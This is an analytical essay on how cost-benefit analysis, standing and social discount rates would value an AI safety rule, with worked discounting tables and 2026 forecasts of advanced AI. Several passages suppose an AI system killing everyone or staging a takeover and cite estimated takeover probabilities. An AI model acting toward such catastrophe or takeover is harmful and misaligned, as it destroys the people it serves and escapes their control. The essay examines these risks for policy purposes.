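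A rule with weaker support is easier to attack, because critics can quote whatever number its analysis does contain. Leiserson's *Reforming regulation* gives an example from tax policy. In 2024 the Treasury announced measures against tax avoidance by large partnerships and expected them to raise more than $100 billion over a decade. When the Trump administration moved to reverse some of these measures, its analysis listed one economic effect, a $163 million saving in compliance costs. It did not count the lost revenue, because formal analysis treats a tax payment as a transfer that leaves society no richer or poorer. An AI safety rule could look just as bad if its analysts put a dollar figure on developers' paperwork but described the catastrophe only in words.

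Cost-benefit rules do little to constrain current American AI policy directly, but they moderately influence how officials argue about it. If Congress ordered Commerce to write binding safety standards, the department's staff would have to estimate the benefits, using the 2003 circular to determine whose lives they could include.

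## Whose interests a cost-benefit analysis counts

If an agency did write an analysis of an AI safety rule, its staff would have to decide whose gains and losses to count. Economists say that the people whose gains and losses are counted have standing. An agency can give standing to someone born in 2150 and still, by discounting, give almost no weight to what happens to them. In climate policy, the discount rate typically determines whether cutting emissions looks worthwhile, according to Revesz and Shahabian's *Climate Change and Future Generations* (2011).

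An AI catastrophe could affect Americans alive now, foreigners, people who will be born whatever the government does, and people who will exist only if the catastrophe is avoided. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis counts living Americans by default and can also count the second and third groups. But it has no category for the last group, which makes up nearly all of the 100 trillion people in the future-generations argument.

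### Americans and foreigners

OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023) was meant to replace a 2003 version that is now back in force. The 2003 version tells agencies to focus on benefits and costs to "citizens and residents of the United States", which includes noncitizens who live in the country. Agencies may also consider effects beyond the borders, but must report them separately. If AI killed everyone, the main analysis would include about 340 million of roughly eight billion deaths, or 4%.

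The 2023 revision kept Americans as the usual focus but let agencies include noncitizens abroad in the main analysis in certain cases. For example, OMB said an agency might do so if harm to foreigners could serve as a proxy for harm to Americans or to national security that was hard to estimate directly, if a legal obligation supported a worldwide count, or if counting worldwide harm might encourage other countries to regulate the same problem. An agency that included foreigners' benefits generally had to include their costs too.

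A rule on frontier AI models might have qualified for a worldwide count because of its effect on other countries, since a dangerous model can do damage far from where its developer trained it. The agency would have needed some reason to think that other governments would follow with similar rules. This ground would have been weak if those governments were more likely to let their own companies overtake American ones.

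OMB's *Preamble* (2023) explains why the office wanted the change. Agencies had long counted some effects on foreigners and left out others, often without saying why. The old wording also confused who is affected with where the effect occurs. An injury to an American living in Paris affects a citizen but happens outside the United States. OMB acknowledged that scholars disagreed about the right scope. It cited work on climate policy by Ted Gayer and Kip Viscusi and, on the other side, by Peter Howard and Jason Schwartz, who defend a global count by arguing that other countries will reciprocate.

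Counting every foreigner at the American value of a statistical life would multiply the dollar value of the deaths by about 24. A rule that narrowly failed when only American deaths were counted could then pass. The future-generations argument has a much larger effect, because it multiplies the number of people at stake by more than 10,000.

### People who will be born anyway

Climate analysis already counts people who do not exist yet. To estimate the damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide, modellers project population, income and temperature over several centuries. They run the model with and without the extra ton and discount the difference to the present. Both runs use the same population, so the modellers can compare how well off people will be in 2150 without knowing who those people are. *U.S. Regulatory Updates to Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2023) points out that federal agencies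 were counting effects on future generations this way before the revision of Circular A-4. Crespi (2011) quotes David Weisbach and Cass Sunstein's remark that most analysts think future generations should count, and probably count equally.

An agency could apply the same approach to an AI takeover that left people alive. Billions of people would be alive in 2150 with or without the takeover, and an analyst could ask how much worse their lives would be under it. Putting a price on lost self-government would be very hard, but those people would have standing. Anyone born in 2040 and killed by an AI disaster in 2060 would also have standing, because the analyst could count that death like any other.

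However, it is hard to tell which people will be born whatever policy is chosen. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a community choosing whether to conserve its natural resources or use them up. Using them up would make people somewhat richer for two centuries and their successors much poorer. But the choice would also affect where people worked, whom they met and when they had children, and a child conceived a month later would be a different child. If the community used up its resources, then after two centuries there might be nobody alive who would have existed if it had conserved them. If the people in this poorer world have lives worth living, it is hard to say whom the policy harmed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

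Crespi thinks cost-benefit analysis may have a fatal flaw. Any social policy slightly alters who meets whom, and the effects spread until they determine the identity of everyone alive. Agencies leave these effects out of their analyses, so Crespi considers their recommendations essentially irrelevant to the real choices. Crespi also argues that trying to include the effects through willingness to pay gives results that don't help in choosing a policy.

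Crespi's objection is serious if cost-benefit analysis has to trace gains and losses to particular individuals, but climate modellers don't do that. They compare the ten billion or so people who would live in a hotter 2150 with the ten billion who would live in a cooler one, and treat the first outcome as worse even if no individual appears in both. Most people would probably agree. The comparison works because the two populations are about the same size, which isn't the case when one of the outcomes is extinction.

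### People who may never be born

Suppose a rule would prevent an AI system from killing everyone in 2060. An analyst could count the ten billion deaths avoided that year. For 2061, though, the analyst would have to compare a world of ten billion people with an empty one. The analyst couldn't use willingness to pay, because a person who never exists has no income to give up and no risk to reduce. The analyst also couldn't add up the catastrophe's harm to the people of 2061, because if it happened, no one would be alive that year.

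The analysis would therefore count only the deaths. It would treat killing all ten billion people as about 1% worse than killing 9.9 billion, although in the second case the survivors might rebuild and have descendants for millions of years. If it also counted the hardship of the survivors and their children, the disaster with survivors could even come out worse. A longtermist would consider this comparison badly wrong, because the deaths of the last 1% would also prevent all future lives, which hold almost all of the value at stake.

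Newborn babies have no willingness to pay either, yet agencies count risks to them, usually by applying figures from studies of adults. OMB could in principle tell agencies to do something similar for people who would otherwise never exist, by assigning a sum to each life that a policy allowed to begin. But a baby who dies has lost something, and reviewers would ask who loses anything when a life never begins. OMB would have to take a side in that philosophical dispute before it could write the instruction.

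Most people think a couple who decide not to have a child harm no one, even if the child would have been happy. If the couple had the child and then neglected her, they would harm her. On the person-affecting view, extinction likewise harms the people it kills but not the descendants they never have. Shulman and Thornley note that many people reject the premise that the absence of later generations would be an overwhelming loss.

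Longtermists reasonably reply that most people also think it would be wrong to conceive a child who was certain to live in agony, and so give some weight to the interests of a person who might never exist. It is awkward to count a terrible life as a reason against creating someone but not count a wonderful life as a reason in favor. A couple who choose not to have children also leave behind a world full of other people's children, so our acceptance of their choice may be a bad guide to judging extinction.

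Agency analysts usually leave out people who might never exist. Their method therefore gives much the same answer about extinction as the person-affecting view would, without any official having to resolve these questions or defend that view.

### How far ahead agencies must look

Under the 2003 circular, agencies should choose a time frame "long enough to encompass all the important benefits and costs" likely to result from a rule. When the effects span generations, agencies should also show how benefits and costs are distributed over time. An agency working under the circular today could therefore include Americans born in 2100 if it had evidence that the rule would affect them.

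The 2023 revision kept this standard and made it harder to evade. OMB told agencies that they generally should not end an analysis just before a change that could turn a net benefit into a net cost, and that they could not shorten it merely because distant effects were uncertain. In its explanation of the draft, OMB said, for example, that an analysis that stopped at 30 years would be insufficient for a rule whose largest effects would arrive later.

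The April 2023 draft also addressed catastrophes, in footnote 19. The footnote said that when a rule might prevent one, "it may be appropriate" to consider the long-run effects on others "including future generations", as well as the effects on the people hit first. It appeared word for word in the final text as footnote 16, and lapsed with the rest of the revision.

*U.S. Regulatory Updates to Benefit-Cost Analysis* welcomed the draft for making clear that agencies should consider future generations whenever they are relevant. That reads too much into the footnote's phrase "may be appropriate". An agency could have ignored the footnote without breaking any instruction, and one that wanted to follow it would have found no method there for valuing the effects. The footnote also covered only people "who would be affected by the catastrophic event". A child who grows up after an economic collapse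 clearly fits this description. OMB did not say whether someone who never exists also fits it, which is the question that divides longtermists from holders of the person-affecting view.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) wanted OMB to go further. In *LawAI’s thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023) asked OMB to require agencies to consider long-run effects, and to consider setting a minimum time frame for every analysis. They cited evidence that people underestimate bad events that are rare or far away, and argued that analysts would look at the distant future too seldom if left to decide for themselves when it matters. They also wanted OMB to define "important" and "likely" effects to clearly include existential threats, even very improbable ones. Otherwise, an agency could leave out a one-in-a-million risk of extinction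 because it was unlikely.

Their other main request was to make distributional analysis standard and, where possible, to include future generations as a group. Distributional analysis shows how a rule's benefits and costs fall on different groups, such as rich and poor households. If a rule cost people now living $300 million and brought $1 billion of benefits to people born after 2050, the analysis would show both figures, which would help an official who cares about fairness between generations. But a distributional table only divides up effects that the analysis has already counted, so adding a row for future generations would not give standing to people who might never exist.

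OMB adopted neither request. The final scope rules set no minimum number of years. The GW Regulatory Studies Center reports that OMB rejected making distributional analysis mandatory and left agencies to decide when to do it and which groups to include.

### What living people would pay

Future people might still enter a cost-benefit analysis indirectly, through living people's concern for them. Altruistic willingness to pay is the amount people would give up to uphold a moral commitment rather than to help themselves. If each of America's about 130 million households would pay $20 a year for a programme that made human extinction slightly less likely, an agency could record a benefit of $2.6 billion a year. Because that benefit is based on what existing households would pay, the agency would not need to decide whether people who never exist have lost anything.

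In *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Posner and Sunstein (2017) argue that cost-benefit analysis should count the real loss people suffer when a value they care about is compromised, and that private willingness to pay is the best measure of that loss. The journal's summary lists future generations among the subjects covered, along with animals, disabled people and victims of rape. Posner and Sunstein accept that the law puts some moral commitments off-limits, and that preventing distress to the people who hold a value is not the main reason to protect it. But they think an agency that ignores these losses might well be acting arbitrarily, and therefore illegally.

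The Justice Department has come close to this approach twice. When it revised its standards for disabled people's access to buildings in 2010, it described a benefit to people with and without disabilities from living in a country that protects disabled people against discrimination, but it did not put a dollar figure on that benefit. For its 2012 rule on rape in prisons, the department valued preventing the most serious category of abuse at $310,000 to $480,000 for each adult victim and $675,000 for each juvenile. It based these figures partly on a survey that asked households what they would pay to reduce crime in their communities, so the answers could reflect concern for neighbours as well as fear for oneself. Both precedents are useful but limited, because neither analysis measured what Americans would pay to uphold a moral principle for its own sake.

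Some economists object that including altruistic willingness to pay counts the same benefit twice. Suppose a flood wall is worth $100 to Maria and costs her $120 in tax, and her brother would pay $30 to make her safer. If an analyst adds his $30 to her $100, the total benefit is $130 and the wall seems worth building. But the wall would leave Maria $20 worse off, so a brother who cared about her welfare as a whole would not want it built. Adding his $30 counts her gain a second time and leaves out his matching concern about her tax bill.

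The reply to this double-counting objection is that many moral commitments do not simply reflect the beneficiaries' own gains. A person may think the state must never tolerate rape in its prisons, whatever the prisoners themselves would pay to prevent it. On Posner and Sunstein's account, that person suffers a loss of their own when the state does tolerate it. The objection is even weaker for people who might never exist, because the analysis has not counted any benefit to them that a living person's concern could duplicate. The objection still applies to people who will be born anyway, if the agency has already counted them directly.

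Measuring the concern is harder than defending it. In a survey from the early 1990s, researchers asked people what they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. On average, people offered $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. If people respond to extinction in the same way, they might offer $20 whether a programme cut the risk by one in a thousand or one in a million, and an agency could not tell from their answers which programme was worth its cost. The agency would also have to count moral commitments on the other side, such as a belief that slowing AI would wrongly deny cures to the sick.

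Even with a perfect survey, the value assigned to future generations would depend on how much living people care about them. If people stopped caring, the measured benefit would fall to zero, even though the number of future people would not have changed. A strong longtermist will find that unacceptable as ethics, but Shulman and Thornley accept it as a rule for governments. They think governments should fund measures that mainly help the far future, such as refuges, when present people are willing to pay for them. They suggest that longtermists who want more spending try to persuade present people to care more.

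## How the social discount rate works

An analyst who gives standing to people born in 2150 still has to convert what happens to them into today's dollars. The formula is compound interest run backwards:

PV = B / (1 + r)^t

B is the benefit, t is the number of years until it arrives, r is the social discount rate, or the yearly discount rate a government uses, and PV is the present value, or what the benefit is worth today. Analysts remove inflation before discounting. In an example from White House economists, inflation is 3%, so $103 a year from now buys what $100 buys today. A discount rate of 2% then reduces the $100 to $98.

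Here is what $1 million of benefit is worth today at three rates that the US government has used:

| Benefit arrives in | At 2% | At 3% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $820,000 | $744,000 | $508,000 |
| 50 years | $372,000 | $228,000 | $34,000 |
| 100 years | $138,000 | $52,000 | $1,150 |
| 500 years | $50 | $0.38 | $0.000000002 |

The choice of discount rate matters moderately for benefits ten years away, but a benefit a century away is worth 120 times as much today at 2% as at 7%.

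Discounting gives bizarre results when the benefit is the survival of humanity. The Department of Transportation values preventing one death at $11.8 million, so the deaths of eight billion people would count as a loss of about $94,000 trillion. If the value per death stayed the same, preventing that loss 500 years from now would be worth $4.7 trillion today at a 2% discount rate, $36 billion at 3%, and about $190 at 7%.

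Discounting also caps the value of a very long future. At a discount rate of r, a benefit that recurs every year forever is worth only 1/r years of that benefit, which is 50 years' worth at 2%, 33 at 3% and 14 at 7%. The future-generations argument rests on the possibility that human life will last a billion years. If the population and the value of a year of life stay constant, those billion years count for about as much at 3% as 33 undiscounted years.

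### The Ramsey rule

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, worked out the basic reasoning in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), and economists still build discount rates with the formula that bears his name. It takes four steps:

1. An extra pound does less good for a rich person than for a poor one. Economists often assume that its value to someone who consumes an amount c is proportional to 1/c^μ. The number μ measures the curvature of utility, or how quickly extra money loses its value. If μ is 1, a person who is twice as rich gets half as much good from the pound. If μ is 2, the richer person gets a quarter as much.
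2. Suppose consumption per person grows by g a year. After t years people consume (1 + g)^t times as much as now, so an extra pound does 1/(1 + g)^(μt) times as much good.
3. Suppose the government also applies pure time preference and marks down welfare itself by δ a year. This multiplies the result by 1/(1 + δ)^t.
4. The discount rate r has to produce the same markdown as those two effects together, so 1 + r = (1 + δ)(1 + g)^μ. When the percentages are small, this is very nearly r = δ + μg.

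With growth of 2% a year, people are twice as rich after 35 years. If μ is 1, an extra pound will then do half as much good as it does now, so it is worth 50p today. Pure time preference of 0.5% a year reduces that by 16%, to 42p, which is what a discount rate of 2.5% gives over 35 years.

The rule works for small changes to a future whose general course the analyst takes as given. A new bridge won't alter Britain's growth rate, but an AI catastrophe would, so a policy to prevent one is partly a choice between different values of g. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), written for the Treasury, describes a similar problem with what officials call transformational projects. It recommends that analysts drop the standard rate for the largest of these and compare directly how well off people would be with and without the project.

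### Four reasons for discounting

δ accounts for impatience. A government that sets δ at 0.5% treats a headache fifty years from now as about a fifth less bad than the same headache today, even if the sufferer is no richer and is certain to exist.

The μg term reflects the expectation that future people will be richer, which is compatible with caring about them equally. It is a reason to discount their money, but not obviously their lives. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), guidance that British officials followed until October, gave a standard rate of 3.5% but a rate of 1.5% for effects on life and health, because an extra year of life does not yield less welfare as incomes rise. Health benefits of £1 million arriving in fifty years were valued at £496,000, and other benefits of £1 million at £197,000.

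Returns on capital give a third reason to discount, which doesn't depend on whether people become better or worse off. If a fund earns 7% a year, $34,000 invested today will grow to $1 million in fifty years. A project that costs $100,000 and yields $1 million in fifty years therefore looks wasteful, since the government could invest the $100,000 and hand over nearly $3 million instead. Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit object in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992) that this argument works only if someone actually invests the money and passes on the proceeds. If the government cancels the project and taxpayers spend their savings on holidays, people in the future get neither the project nor the fund. Extinction strengthens the objection, because nobody would be left to receive the money.

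The last reason for discounting is that nobody may be there to enjoy the benefit. Even someone who gives every generation equal weight should value a sea wall less if the town behind it may be empty by the time the sea rises. In his 2006 review of climate change for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern rejected impatience as a reason to discount, but he still discounted welfare by 0.1% a year to allow for the possibility of human extinction. That rate implies roughly a 10% chance of extinction per century.

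### Catastrophe inside the British rate

The Treasury used a much larger allowance for catastrophe than Stern did and included it in the discount rate for every project. Its formula was r = δ + μg + L, where L stood for "catastrophic risk". It set δ at 0.5%, μ at 1, g at 2% and L at 1%, for a total of 3.5%.

It was never clear what the 1% value of L measured. HM Treasury described L as an allowance for unpredictable risks that appraisals normally leave out, such as natural disasters, plus a small premium because most projects pay off best when the economy is doing well. Freeman and Groom found that the guidance mixed existential risk, individual mortality and the risk of obsolescence "in unspecified quantities". If L had been purely a yearly chance of extinction, humanity would have had a 37% chance of surviving the next century, which the Treasury presumably did not believe.

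Including catastrophic risk in the discount rate does little harm when assessing a road or a hospital, but it makes the analysis circular when a policy is meant to reduce that risk. If the whole 1% were a yearly chance that everyone dies, humanity could expect about another 100 years, leaving aside impatience and growth. An AI safety programme that halved the risk to 0.5% would raise this to about 200 years, adding a century of human life. But an analyst who uses the official rate assumes a 1% risk whether or not the programme goes ahead, so the result is 100 years in both cases and the programme appears to achieve nothing.

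The analyst could instead count the deaths that the programme prevents as a benefit and leave L in the rate. The programme would then get some credit, but the analyst would be discounting its benefits for the risk of the disaster it makes less likely. The distortion grows with the danger. If officials came to believe that the yearly risk was 3% and raised L to match, the analysis would put a lower value on prevention in later decades, even though the case for it had become stronger.

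To count a programme's effect on extinction risk, analysts can take that risk out of the discount rate and estimate the chance of survival in each year with and without the programme. The theory allows this because, as Freeman and Groom note, an analyst can replace any adjustment to the discount rate with an adjustment to expected benefits that gives the same present value. It is harder in practice because someone has to estimate how far the programme would lower the risk. Officials don't have to make that estimate when they use a standard rate.

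In their June 2026 review, Freeman and Groom recommended a headline rate of 3%, made up of a 2% risk-free rate and a 1% risk premium. They kept L at 1% but redefined it as compensation for the tendency of ordinary projects to pay off most when people are already well off and need the benefits least. The risk of disasters would separately lower the risk-free rate by 0.5 points, because people who fear a severe slump have a reason to save. An extra pound will be worth a great deal to them if the slump comes.

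This reverses the effect of disasters on the rate, which makes sense if the disaster leaves survivors, because resources set aside for them are worth more if the disaster has made them poor. If it kills everyone, those resources are worth nothing.

Freeman and Groom also proposed a special rate of 1.5% for what they call social insurance, meaning projects that protect society in its worst periods. Their examples include pandemic preparedness and defence against the largest terrorist attacks. Under their schedule, £1 million of benefit a century from now would be worth about £78,000 today for an ordinary project and £339,000 for social insurance. A department could reasonably argue that AI safety testing belongs with pandemic preparedness, though it would need the Treasury's consent. The reasoning also applies better to a disaster that leaves impoverished survivors than to extinction.

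The Treasury announced on September 4 that it would lower the rate, according to Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026), and updated the Green Book on October 28. Britain's headline rate is now 3%. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works. They also promised to review the rate every five years.

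### American rates since 1972

American officials have mostly taken their rates from financial markets instead of calculating them from δ, μ and g. In 1972 OMB told agencies to discount at 10%, its estimate of what private investment earned before tax and after inflation. In 1992 it lowered the rate to 7% on the same reasoning.

Circular A-4 added a second rate in 2003. Agencies had to calculate a regulation's net benefits at 7%, assuming its costs displaced private investment, and again at 3%, assuming they reduced household consumption. OMB based the 3% on the return that savers had earned on long-term government debt over the previous thirty years. That return had fallen by 2023, and the revised circular used 2%. It also dropped the 7% rate and told agencies to account for lost investment directly. For example, an analyst might count $100 million of displaced investment as a $120 million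 cost instead of discounting every future benefit at 7%. The reinstatement of the 2003 circular in 2025 restored the 7% and 3% rates.

White House economists had defended the 2% rate with the example of the HPV vaccine, which cuts the incidence of cervical cancer by 90%. A girl who gets it at ten typically benefits about forty years later, and the economists valued the average benefit at that time at $4,500 or more. A $4,500 benefit then is worth about $2,040 today at 2%, $1,380 at 3% and $300 at 7%. At 7%, the vaccine might fail a cost-benefit test.

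An AI safety rule would probably also look worst at 7%, and that might be the more relevant rate, because developers would likely pay for compliance with money they would otherwise invest.

The 2003 circular makes some allowance for later generations. OMB observed that people are impatient about their own consumption, but doubted whether society should show the same preference when choosing between its own welfare and that of later generations. Because future citizens cannot take part in such choices, it wrote, "today's society must act with some consideration of their interest." An agency whose rule has important effects across generations may therefore, but need not, add a calculation at a "lower but positive" rate to the required results at 3% and 7%. OMB cited estimates from 1% to 3% for this lower rate. At 1%, $1 million a century from now is worth about $370,000 today.

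OMB also publishes a separate set of rates every year that is easily mistaken for these. *2026 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2026) lists inflation-adjusted rates that rise from 1.1% for three-year projects to 2.0% for those of twenty years or more. Agencies use them for questions such as whether to lease or buy a building, and Vought states that they "do not apply to regulatory analysis" or to cost-benefit analysis of public investment. They still slightly weaken the case for the 2003 circular's 3% rate, because they are OMB's own forecast of interest rates on government debt, the kind of return that the 3% was meant to reflect. At long maturities, they match the 2% that the administration withdrew.

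### The dispute over pure time preference

In 1928, Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyments in comparison with earlier ones, and blamed the practice on a weak imagination. He had been more relaxed about discounting in 1925, when he told a Cambridge discussion society that the world would one day cool and everything would die, but that "its present value at compound discount is almost nothing."

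Cowen and Parfit ask readers to imagine learning, at twenty-one, that they must soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted a second helping of dessert. At any constant discount rate above zero, a small pleasure outweighs a death that comes late enough. They think that distance in time often comes with things that do matter, such as uncertainty, and that governments should allow for those directly. Similarly, aid sent a long way may be less likely to arrive, but few people would conclude that suffering matters 1% less for every hundred miles.

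The philosopher John Broome explains in *Discounting the Future* (1994) why economists and philosophers often misunderstand each other about discounting. Economists mostly discount commodities, such as money, timber or steel, while philosophers are usually thinking of people's well-being. Someone can consistently believe that a tonne of steel in 2100 is worth less than a tonne today and that a year of happiness in 2100 is worth as much as a year of happiness today. Broome also doubts that market interest rates can settle the ethical question, because future people do not yet lend or borrow.

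Defenders of pure time preference often start from how people behave. William Nordhaus, in his 2007 review of Stern's work, argued that a discount rate should fit the returns and savings observed in real economies. With pure time preference of 1.5%, a μ of 2 and growth of 2%, the Ramsey rule gives 5.5%, close to the return on capital. Stern's assumptions gave about 1.4%. At Stern's rate, a benefit a century away is worth over fifty times as much as at Nordhaus's, which largely explains why Stern wanted much faster cuts in emissions.

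A related worry is that impartiality would require people today to sacrifice too much. In a simple model in which capital earns 4% a year, Partha Dasgupta calculated in 2007 that Stern's assumptions would require people to save 97.5% of their output. But the model leaves out technical progress, which makes later generations richer without any saving. Raising μ to 2 also lowers the figure to about 49%. Someone who thinks the sacrifice excessive can therefore choose a higher μ, which gives more weight to people today because they are poorer, without deciding that later people matter less.

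The democratic defence of discounting is harder for a longtermist to dismiss. Stephen Marglin argued in 1963 that a democratic government should reflect only the preferences of its present citizens. If they are impatient, an economist at OMB has no mandate to overrule them. Cowen and Parfit answer that even if the decision belongs to citizens, they still need to know what they ought to choose. That seems right as ethics, but it does not give the economist a mandate to overrule them. A better reply for the economist is that people's impatience about their own holidays is poor evidence that they want to discount other people's lives, a point OMB partly acknowledged in 2003.

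Parfit also considered the defence that people may favour their own children over strangers. He agreed that they may, to some extent, but a parent's concern doesn't shrink towards nothing by a fixed percentage every year, and beyond a few generations everyone is about equally a stranger.

The dispute over pure time preference affects only a small part of the British discount rate for money. Removing pure time preference would have cut the old rate from 3.5% to 3%. The Treasury already asked for a second calculation without it for projects whose effects lasted more than fifty years, because it accepted Stern's view that impatience could not justify large, irreversible transfers of wealth from the future to the present. The change raised the present value of £1 million due in a century from £51,000 to £77,000. Freeman and Groom, who would keep pure time preference (δ) at 0.5%, advised the Treasury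 to drop the second calculation and have officials publish undiscounted costs and benefits year by year, so that ministers could discuss fairness separately.

The dispute matters much more for lives, because the old health rate of 1.5% consisted entirely of 0.5% for impatience and 1% for catastrophe. An analyst who rejected the impatience component and accounted for catastrophe in the survival estimates instead would not discount future lives at all.

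### Rates that fall with distance

Uncertainty about the right discount rate is a reason to use lower rates for the distant future, even for an analyst with no view on the ethics. Martin Weitzman showed this in 1998 in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. The present value of $1 million in a century is $370,000 at 1% and $1,150 at 7%, and the average of those is about $185,000. A single rate of 1.7% would give the same result, while the average rate of 4% would give only about $20,000. Over 500 years the equivalent single rate falls to 1.1%, because by then the 7% case contributes almost nothing to the average present value.

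Britain adopted declining rates in 2003. Under the old schedule, officials used 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that. Each rate applied only to the years in its own band, so officials discounted a benefit in year 40 at 3.5% for 30 years and at 3% for ten. Freeman and Groom used British consumption data from 1830 to 2025 to test whether rates should decline. They found that ordinary ups and downs in growth were too mild to justify much of a decline, but the possibility of a lasting shift to slower growth did justify one. They recommended 3%, 2.5% and 2.25% for the same three periods.

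These schedules help the future-generations argument less than they might, because HM Treasury has since 2018 limited present-value calculations to 125 years, which leaves out nearly all of the people the argument is about. Freeman and Groom think that tiny errors in the rate compound too much over longer periods for any schedule to be reliable. Beyond 125 years they recommend a direct analysis of welfare, which would at least let an official present the distant future to a minister, though not as a standard number.

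Economists who study discounting disagree less about the rate than about the reasons for it. Moritz Drupp and colleagues, including Freeman and Groom, surveyed more than 200 experts for *Discounting Disentangled* (2018). The median recommended long-term rate was 2%, and more than three-quarters of the experts found that rate acceptable. About nine in ten were comfortable with some rate between 1% and 3%. That range includes Britain's new headline rate and the lower of the two American rates, but not the 7% that American agencies must also use. For pure time preference, the median answer was 0.5%, but the most common answer was zero. Most respondents did not simply follow the Ramsey rule when they chose a discount rate.

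## Whether discounting matters if catastrophe could arrive within decades

Discounting shrinks benefits most when they are centuries away, and many forecasters now expect AI to match the best human experts within a few years or decades. A near danger only partly removes the problem, because a catastrophe takes future years of life from the people it kills and from everyone who would have come after them. A catastrophe in 2030 would prevent people from living in 2050, in 2500 and perhaps a billion years from now, and a fixed discount rate reduces the value of each of those years according to its distance from today.

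### When people would die

Agencies usually count a death as a single loss in the year it happens. At a discount rate of 2%, a death ten years from now counts 82% as much as a death today, and a death twenty years from now counts 67% as much. At 7%, the figures are 51% and 26%.

Preventing a death twenty years from now is worth 2.6 times as much at a 2% discount rate as at 7%. Estimates of the probability of catastrophe differ by much more. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists figures from below 0.01%, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to above 95%, for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Even two less extreme estimates, the 0.38% it gives for superforecasters (people with strong records at prediction) and Toby Ord's 10%, differ by a factor of 26. Someone analyzing a near-term catastrophe should therefore focus much more on its probability than on the discount rate.

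Shulman and Thornley base their calculation of the benefits to people alive today on the risk that Americans will die in a catastrophe within the next decade. Even at a 7% annual discount rate, preventing any of those deaths would count for more than half as much as preventing a death now.

### When the lost lives would have been lived

Discounting weakens the future-generations argument much more. Even if the catastrophe is due tomorrow, a constant benefit that lasts forever counts as only about 50 years' worth at a 2% discount rate and 14 at 7%. If the catastrophe is ten years away, the 50 years falls only to 41.

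Most of the capped value also comes early. At 2%, half of it comes from the first 35 years, and at 7%, from the first ten. Suppose everyone alive today has forty years left and the population would otherwise stay the same size. At 2%, those forty years are worth about 27 years, so all later generations add only 23. At 7%, living people account for more than 13 of the 14 years, and all later generations add about one. An official who discounts years of life at 7% therefore has almost no reason to treat extinction as worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, however soon it happens.

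The cap is higher if the yearly benefit grows, either because there are more people or because each year of life is worth more. If the benefit grows at a rate g, the endless stream is worth 1/(r − g) years of the initial benefit. Growth of 1% a year raises the cap from 50 years to 100 at a discount rate of 2%, but only from 14 to 17 at 7%. If the growth rate equals the discount rate, there is no cap, but it is hard to see how such growth could last. A population that grew by 1% a year would multiply by more than 10^43 in ten thousand years.

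A lower discount rate does more. At the 0.1% that Nicholas Stern used for welfare, the cap is 1,000 years, twenty times the cap at 2% but still tiny compared with a billion. Uncertainty about the rate also raises the cap if analysts average present values, as Martin Weitzman proposed. With equal chances of 1% and 7%, the cap is 57 years, compared with 25 at the average rate of 4%. If there is even a 1% chance that the right rate is zero, a billion-year future is worth at least ten million years. The future-generations argument is then nearly as strong as it was without discounting, but it again justifies the unlimited spending that Shulman and Thornley think no democracy would accept.

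### Forecasts from late 2026

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher. OpenAI believes it has already built a "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The 2028 date is a company's goal for one occupation, so it shouldn't count as a forecast that AI will surpass people at everything.

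The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives some of the earliest dates for advanced AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their biggest reason for revising their forecast was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate.

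Others expect a longer wait. In the discussion *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives a median date of 2040 for full automation. He doubts that AI systems could keep speeding up AI research for long without more computing power and data, but sees about a 20% chance that this feedback loop will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that a panel surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May gave a median of 2050 for AI that outperforms experts in the top tenth on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost.

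If people died in the year each milestone arrived, a death would keep this much of its value today, counting whole years from 2026:

| Forecast or target | Year | At 2% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues: AI replaces human AI researchers | 2027 | 98% | 93% |
| OpenAI: automated AI researcher | 2028 | 96% | 87% |
| Patel: AI matches the best experts in every field | 2030 | 92% | 76% |
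| Erdil: full automation | 2040 | 76% | 39% |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | 2050 | 62% | 20% |

Discounting seriously weakens the case for prevention only when a late date is combined with the 7% rate. Recent experience gives some reason to favour the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, AI experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. But forecasters who are right about 18 months of progress could still be wrong about when AI will surpass people at everything.

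These dates are also mostly for capabilities, and a very capable AI system need not kill anyone. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, is unusual in estimating how soon the danger itself could arrive. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he puts the risk of an AI takeover over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. Even a 7% discount rate removes less than a tenth of the value of preventing deaths that soon.

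### Where the rate still decides

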